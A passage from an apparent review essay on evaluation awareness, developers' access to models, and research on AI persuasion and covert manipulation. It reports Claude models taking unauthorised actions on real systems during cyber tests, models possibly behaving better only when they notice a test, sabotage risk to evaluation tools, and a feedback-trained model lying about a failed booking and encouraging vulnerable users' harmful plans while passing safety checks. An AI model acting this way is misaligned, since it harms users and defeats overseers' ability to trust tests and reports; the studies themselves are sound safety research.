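A bad test result is usually more informative than a good one, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise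 refuse.

Researchers therefore need to know how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to look for this awareness in transcripts of its automated audits, including awareness the model had not stated. They linked it to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

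Two organisations with good access can still disagree about what a result means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depended on noticing the test might not.

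### What developers can do that AI systems cannot

Developers can study a model in ways that nobody can study a person. They can copy it and run it thousands of times from the same starting point, and it won't remember earlier attempts. They can change one word of its instructions or one part of its activations and see what changes in its behavior. They can record everything it computes and have other models search the records. If they don't like what they find, they can retrain it.

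An AI system can't do any of this to its user. For example, it can't rewind a conversation to test whether a different argument would have worked better. Its closest substitute for a copy of the user is a digital twin, and the twins in Peng's study predicted people's answers to new questions poorly.

This advantage is large and already useful. To find out whether a man cheats less when he believes he is being tested, a psychologist would have to compare him with other men, or test him twice and hope the first test didn't affect the second. With Fable 5.2, peralice could run the same experiment by adding one line to a prompt. Even an incomplete chain of thought gives more insight into a model than most people ever get into a colleague.

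Developers can also search for misbehaviour on a scale impossible with human staff. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others that were similar or worse.

But Anthropic had missed one of the four incidents in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The incident happened in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. To find it, someone had to know where to look as well as have the record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.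 Anthropic's access had helped it investigate the incidents more than it had helped it foresee them.

One risk of using AI to study AI is that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools designed to catch it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the infrastructure for evaluating those same models. IAPS presents sabotage as a risk and doesn't claim that either model sabotaged anything.

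What developers learn about a model also goes out of date quickly. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, barely reacted to peralice's extra line, but Fable 5.2, out by mid-November, reacted strongly. People change too, but more slowly, so an AI system's knowledge of how people respond to flattery or fear will probably stay useful much longer than a researcher's knowledge of how one model responds to a test.

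For now, developers' access is most useful for questions they can ask in advance and test easily, such as whether a change in wording makes a model cheat more. It helps much less with rare behaviour or with what a model does when it believes nobody is checking, which matter most if the model may be trying to mislead people.

### Who has access

| Who | What they can use | What they usually lack |
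|---|---|---|
| User | Replies, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Activations and controlled repeat runs |
| Researcher paying for access | As many repeat runs as they can afford | Activations of closed models |
| Outside evaluator | Early access and some of the developer's own results | Time, and access throughout training |
| Developer | All of these, plus activations and training records | A reliable way to predict rare or unobserved behaviour |

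Outside evaluators see more than the public does but depend heavily on the developer. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and could see the model's reasoning. To assess how well the model could do AI research, METR relied mainly on background knowledge of trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

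Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. It points out that some recent incidents arose long before release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds.

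Researchers can examine the activations of open models without the developer's permission, as Chen's team did with Llama, but their findings may not apply to the closed models most people use. Users benefit from this work only indirectly, if developers and evaluators find problems and act on them. A customer who wonders whether a shopping assistant is steering her towards a more expensive laptop cannot check by changing the assistant's instructions and rerunning the conversation. The shop can run that test, but it may have written the original instructions.

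## Do AI systems persuade better because they model people better?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. Most of this advantage seems to come from how much the systems can write in a few minutes. Giving the systems information about the person they are trying to persuade has usually added little, though it made a large difference in a game that the persuader loses by mentioning the wrong fact.

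Language models' advantage in persuasion is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. More than half of its comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and many of the models were versions of GPT-3.

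### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

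A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, to measure how much people's ratings can drift between two surveys when nobody has argued with them. If ratings rose by 1 point in the control group and 13 points after a persuasive chat, the estimated effect of persuasion would be 12 points.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, with experts competing for £1,000 cash bonuses. Debaters who had competed at world championships chose their issues, researched them beforehand and practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

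AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than laypeople did, 6.0 more than the elite debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, so AI's effect was nearly twice theirs.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments in their conversations. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

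In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Someone deciding whether to give £500 might be harder to persuade.

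The conditions may also not have suited the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and canvassers are used to talking to people rather than writing. The persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

### Ten months later

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

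An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers. It also fades at a rate that roughly fits earlier evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and in the 2026 experiments about 14% of AI's effect remained after ten months. A shift of 1.9 points from one short chat could still matter in a close referendum if a campaign could get enough voters to take part. Whether repeated or covert influence over several weeks has a larger effect is a separate question.

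### Slowing the AI down

The AI systems in these experiments replied in less than a second with messages that averaged 294 words, faster than any human can type. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The models did not keep to a word limit reliably, so the researchers adjusted the limit they requested every day. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment and the goal was 51, they would ask it for 41 from then on.

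| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

When held to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

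Claim density also predicted which persuaders did well. Across 13 groups, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group shifted people's views. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer clearly differed. Because the 89% describes group averages, it doesn't show that the number of claims predicts whether a particular person changes their mind.

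The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, accounting for 75% of the variation. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

A different explanation is that AI sounds more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked a language model's advantage over human persuaders with a financial incentive partly to its use of maximisers, words such as "completely" and "absolutely". Maximisers do not explain the 2026 results, in which AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did.

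### Volume or insight?

The slowed-down AI had the same knowledge of people, so if it had been winning by finding the one argument that suited each listener, it should have kept much of its lead with 55 well-chosen words. The participants' ratings also suggest that it was not winning this way. Slowing the AI down lowered its scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned by almost 12 points out of 100, and its score for making people feel understood by about 7.

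Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

Volume can make up for a lack of insight. Suppose that one argument in ten would work on a given listener, and the persuader has no idea which. The chance that *n* random arguments include at least one that works is

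1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 72% for 12 arguments and 98% for 37. Someone who understood the listener would need only one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason why more claims persuade more people. Alternatively, each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment shows that the AI needed its extra volume to beat the debaters, but it can't show that the AI had no insight into its listeners. At human speed, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, so it must have chosen its words fairly well, and a good model of the listener may have helped. The limits on speed and length also gave it fewer chances to use any insight it had, since a persuader who can make only 12 claims can't respond as often to what the listener says. The researchers counted claims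 and checked their accuracy, but they did not measure how well each claim fitted the person who read it.

The researchers had also told the AI to argue with facts, so the number of claims was bound to matter. But they chose that strategy because it had already proved more persuasive than the alternatives. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to language models that used one of eight strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

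The instruction to use facts also made claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Even so, a company that trains a model to persuade may end up with one that misleads people, without asking it to.

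### Three proposals

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to test planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what they do. Predicting where Sally will look for her marble in the Sally-Anne test doesn't require this, because the person answering doesn't have to influence Sally. In the game, an irrelevant argument can make the persuader fail, whereas in most conversations it does little harm.

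In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Every proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but four of them are hidden from the target. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and picks the proposal that looks best given what it knows.

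The table below completes one of Moore's examples with values that fit the rules of the game. The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally. An asterisk marks an effect that the target doesn't know about at the start and therefore counts as zero.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's total at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
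| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development, A and C are tied at 1, and the target stays with C. If the persuader also reveals that C makes AI less safe, C drops to 0 and the target switches to A. The persuader should stop there, because going on to list the advantages of B will lead the target to choose B.

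The right facts to share depend on what the target wants. If this target disliked fast development, telling it about A's effect on speed would make A less attractive. In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge. In the other half, the persuader had to ask about them.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

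(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of mentioning neither of the two facts that spoil the plan, and the part in brackets is the chance of then mentioning both of the needed facts. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%.

### A program and a person as targets

Moore and colleagues compared how well people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, could persuade a target. The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to facts about the proposals. In the second, it was a person playing a role with assigned values, and in the third, it was a person acting on their own views. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

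| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When the program's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. In one game it began by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the target disliked. Its 65% shows that it could calculate well, but it didn't reliably find out what it needed to know before it started arguing.

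With human targets, o3 asked even fewer questions, about one every two games when the targets' minds were hidden, yet it succeeded about half the time. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically clear only when the target's mind was revealed. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 had done worse than people at persuading the program, but it did not do worse at persuading human targets.

People are easier to persuade than the program, partly because they often say what they want without being asked. They may also go along with the persuader when two proposals look equally good, whereas the program sticks with its original choice. In the role-playing experiment, the human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the program would have chosen, so o3 was not simply tricking them into bad decisions.

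However, these reasons probably don't explain all of o3's success. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same messages. In the role-playing games with hidden minds, o3's messages persuaded people 51% of the time but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Both o3 and the human persuaders were therefore relying on something other than a careful choice of facts.

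o3 invented details. In a game about ocean energy, the rules specified only whether each proposal would help or harm energy production, marine life and the local economy. When a participant asked how one proposal would help marine life, o3 described slow turbines that would prevent fish strikes and a coral restoration fund that would receive 2% of the project's revenue. The participant chose that proposal. A persuader that knows nothing about a listener can still mislead them if they have no way to check its claims.

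### How far the game can be trusted

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. This is a reasonable reading of the first experiment, but o3 could have failed there for other reasons. It may have had trouble planning over several messages or keeping track of what it had learned. It was also trained on human conversation, where people usually help each other along, and the program gave it very little help.

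The results of the experiments with people are less certain. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 games in the role-playing experiment because the target's first choice did not match their assigned values. In the experiment with people's own views, they dropped 224 of 422 for a similar reason. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. With the dropped games included, o3 still beat human persuaders when the target's mind was revealed, but its benefit from seeing the target's mind was no longer statistically clear.

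o3 is also an old model. The newer GPT-5 did about as well as people against an adaptive employer in Sohail's inspection game, so a newer model might be better at finding out what a target wants. An assistant with long-term memory may not need to ask, because its notes about a user, if accurate, would put it closer to o3's position in the games where it could see the target's state of mind.

### What a profile adds

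Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade, a result that Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Sensed but Not Told*. This comparison doesn't show how much the information contributed. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants each for GPT-4 with and without the information, which would be too few to detect a small benefit from it.

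The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to measure small effects, and they tested three kinds of personalisation. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with the participants' attitudes and nine further details, such as age and political party. They also used this information to train a separate model to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation made the AI 0.43 points more persuasive on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts added about five times as much as personalisation did on average.

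The 0.43 figure leaves out whatever a model learns during the conversation. Even a model without a profile could read everything the participant typed, and a message like "I'm a nurse and I'm exhausted" contains useful personal information. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Some of that gain may have come from the model responding to each person, but a conversation also let it say more.

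Another result from the same experiments suggests that the choice of reply matters as well as the number of claims. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. When open models generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction, they became 2.32 points more persuasive. They also made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough, and the selected replies may have been more persuasive to everyone. But a system that predicts how its listener will react to each reply is doing a simple kind of social modelling, even if it has no model of why the reply works.

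Language models may also adapt to a listener's style without a profile of them. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had older models such as GPT-3.5 answer posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models tended to mirror the purpose of the original post, for example by answering an offer of trust with trust. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human reply that had done so. The posters never saw the AI's replies, so the study doesn't show whether those replies would have persuaded them.

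### The wrong profile

A wrong profile can make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans short appeals from cancer charities, written by GPT-4.5 or by people. Each participant saw some appeals written for someone of their own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, some for a general audience, and some for a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

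In the first experiment, with 658 participants, appeals written with a true profile of the reader raised no more money than appeals written without a profile, and a false profile reduced donations. In the second, with 642 participants, people gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus after appeals with a true profile, compared with 11.1% after generic appeals and 11.0% after those with a false profile. Compared with a generic appeal, a true profile added about a quarter of a cent to the average donation. GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments.

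The effect of a mistake was clearer in people's ratings of the appeals. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's appeals at 4.93 out of 7 with a true profile and 4.94 with none, but only 4.55 with a false one. The false profiles were wrong about nearly everything, so an ordinary error would probably lower ratings less. Still, if an AI system relies on stereotypes, its wrong guesses could hurt its persuasiveness more than its right guesses help.

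These profiles were crude, and none of the experiments tested one with details as personal as a death in the family. Two retired churchgoers who vote the same way may have very different reasons for giving to a cancer charity, and a system that knew one of them had lost a sister to the disease could write that person a much more effective appeal.

### Heart rate and pupils

Wei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use signals that people don't choose to send. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with GPT-4 Turbo about their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it secretly had this data. Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side in the conversations with the data.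 Both results are on 7-point scales.

That would be almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than any profile added in the 2025 experiments. But with so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 18 points.

It is also unclear whether the signals made the difference. When the chatbot received them, it also received instructions to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument. Otherwise it received neither the signals nor the instructions. It asked fewer questions when it had both, and a more assertive style might have persuaded people by itself. Wei and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate, much as Caffier and colleagues used false profiles. If the chatbot persuaded people just as well, the difference would not have come from reading their signals.

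The researchers ran part of this check on the chatbot's replies in a preliminary test. Judges saw signs that it was adapting to emotion in almost every reply when it had both the signals and the instruction to use them, compared with 15% when it had only the instruction. So the signals did change what it wrote, but this doesn't show that it understood what the person was feeling, since a racing heart can come from anger, interest or the warmth of a headset.

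### When knowing the person matters

The benefit of knowing the listener ranges from almost nothing in political conversations to 59 percentage points for o3 against Moore's rational program. The most likely reason is that a wrong argument does more harm in Moore's game, where one fact too many can make the target choose a rival proposal. Someone discussing rail fares with a chatbot can ignore nine weak arguments and be persuaded by the tenth, so the chatbot gains little by knowing in advance which one will work.

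Many real attempts to influence people lie somewhere in between. A salesman who mentions the warranty may remind a customer that the rival product has a longer one. A fraudster who gets one detail of a victim's bank account wrong may permanently lose the victim's trust. A negotiator who reveals too much gives the other side information it can use. An AI system that modelled people well would have a larger advantage in these situations than in the political chats researchers have mostly studied.

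Information about a person also helps more when it bears directly on their decision. Moore's persuaders could see exactly what the target wanted and knew, while Caffier's writers had only four demographic facts. If Peng's digital twins are a guide, an AI system with a long record of someone's conversations may know enough to tailor an argument about a subject they have discussed with it, but on most other subjects it would probably persuade them better by presenting many facts.

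## Can AI systems steer people without their noticing?

In most persuasion experiments, people can soon tell which side the chatbot is on. People who don't know that something is trying to influence them have less reason to be on guard. AI systems can already steer people without their knowing it in simple laboratory tasks, and language models can learn to manipulate users without being told to. But in an eight-week experiment on political opinions, covert argument had very little effect.

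### Two squares and a hidden opponent

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), a program steered people's choices in a game. Players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw after each choice whether it had earned them a cent. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would pay. It tried to make the player favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. Even so, 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time on average.

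To build the program, the researchers first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players, teaching it to predict a player's next choice from the previous choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against this imitation player. The adversary earned a point each time the imitation player picked the target square, and it could train for far longer than any human volunteer would tolerate.

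When a real person played, the first network tracked their choices, and the adversary used that network's predictions to place the rewards. Suppose the player has a 90% chance of picking the left square next. They will probably find a reward placed there, but have only a 10% chance of finding one placed on the right. The adversary therefore rewarded the target square when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them.

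In a second task, players pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. This adversary had no information about the individual player and controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. The player received 20 units each round and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Its strategy was much like the sender's in Alon's ultimatum game. Another adversary, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, produced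 a smaller gap than random repayments did, so the same method can serve a benign goal.

This kind of steering requires prediction but no theory of mind. According to the study's supplement, the network that imitated players in the squares game had ten units, and the one for the investment game had three. Each condensed the game so far into a few numbers and turned them into odds for the next move. Nothing in their design represented beliefs or desires, and they could not have solved the false-belief test, which asks where Sally will look for her marble.

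An adversary was less effective against a kind of player it hadn't been trained for. The researchers trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data. The network that imitated people chose the target square only 58% of the time against this adversary, compared with 76% against the one trained for it.

The adversary had an easier task than a chatbot would. It controlled every reward, and in the squares game it had only two possible choices to predict. A chatbot has to respond to whatever its user might say. But its developer can collect reactions from a great many users and train on them directly.

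### Learning from a thumbs-up

Many chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if developers trained a model to earn as much approval as possible. The researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained Meta model, talk to simulated users played by language models. They then trained it to be more likely to give the replies users liked and less likely to give the ones they disliked, and repeated the process several times.

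In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that the booking had gone through. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and liked replies that supported the idea, so the model learned to encourage them.

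Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the users vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified example shows why training would produce a model that treats vulnerable users differently. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. Honesty with everyone would please 98% of users and encouragement for everyone would please 2%, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all of them by giving each group what it approves of.

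The model needs some information about its users to target the vulnerable ones, but not much. Each simulated conversation included background about the user, which for vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the researchers left out the hints about gullibility. Real conversations don't come with this background, but an assistant with long-term memory may have recorded similar information about its users.

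The researchers' attempts to fix the problem were only partly successful. Ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

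Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem either, since a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it replied, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which could have misled a reader too.

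The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit people who do the same, if they exist, but not how common such people are. However, the problem extended beyond one small model. Google's Gemma 2 models, up to three times as large, learned similar behaviour.

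### Flattery

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users and praised them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and believed that together these changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery.

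A model needs little insight to flatter a user, because someone who asks "Was I right to walk out?" has already shown which answer they want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more, so training a model on their ratings would make it more flattering.

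People may prefer a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the model more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and they came away trusting AI more.

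The damage was fairly easy to prevent or undo in this case. A later correction reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a correction helps only if someone knows it is needed, and the people who had been misled had little reason to look for one.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

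*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence on 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

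| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The simplest explanation is that many people rarely talked to the chatbot about the policy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most persuasion experiments ensure the first step by assigning people to a conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may never receive its arguments about economic policy.

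The averages could result from about one participant in ten hearing covert arguments that were as persuasive as the open conversation, or from everyone hearing them and hardly changing their minds. The first possibility would be more worrying, because covert argument would then work well on anyone who happened to bring up the subject.

Hiding an argument can also make it weaker. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to people who were choosing what to get. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored product. More than half did so when the chatbot was free to persuade in any way, even if they had been warned that it would promote certain products. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't argue as forcefully. The AI that beat the debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and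 colleagues relied on many factual claims, which would be difficult to include unnoticed in an answer about a mortgage.

The timing probably matters less. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. But if it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect did in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, about 8 of the 21 points would remain after a month.

Whether an AI gains influence by hiding its intent to persuade depends on what people would otherwise learn. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, though preventing it from using evidence did. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent and its instructions reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, while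 a simple label did little. People may discount a chatbot's arguments more when they know its instructions than when they know only that it is trying to persuade them. The studies also covered different topics, which could explain part of the difference in their results.

### What eight weeks could not test

The stealth chatbot tried to persuade users only when they raised one particular economic policy. People ask chatbots much more often about what to buy, how to treat a rash or whether to leave a job. A system with a hidden goal in one of those areas would have many more chances to pursue it, and could also bring up the subject itself. The stealth chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas flattery works by agreeing with them.

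An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of participants had moved by 50 points and nobody else had moved, the average shift would still have been 1 point. The model in Williams's experiment learned to look for a minority of that size. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to know in advance who was likely to be vulnerable and compare those people across the groups.

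In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI's strong results in persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world, where he finds no evidence of them. His argument is a fair challenge to predictions that AI will soon swing elections, but it is less reassuring about covert influence, which is hard to detect when it works. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked actors used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. People directed those efforts, and the reports don't show how often AI succeeds in influencing anyone.

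Testing covert influence on people without their consent raises ethical problems. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI agents post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They discontinued the experiment, which drew heavy criticism. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the agents used.

### Attempts and effects

A model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change someone's mind without manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured both propensity and efficacy in their nine studies. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. They call this "persuasive" efficacy, because honest arguments may have caused some of the change.

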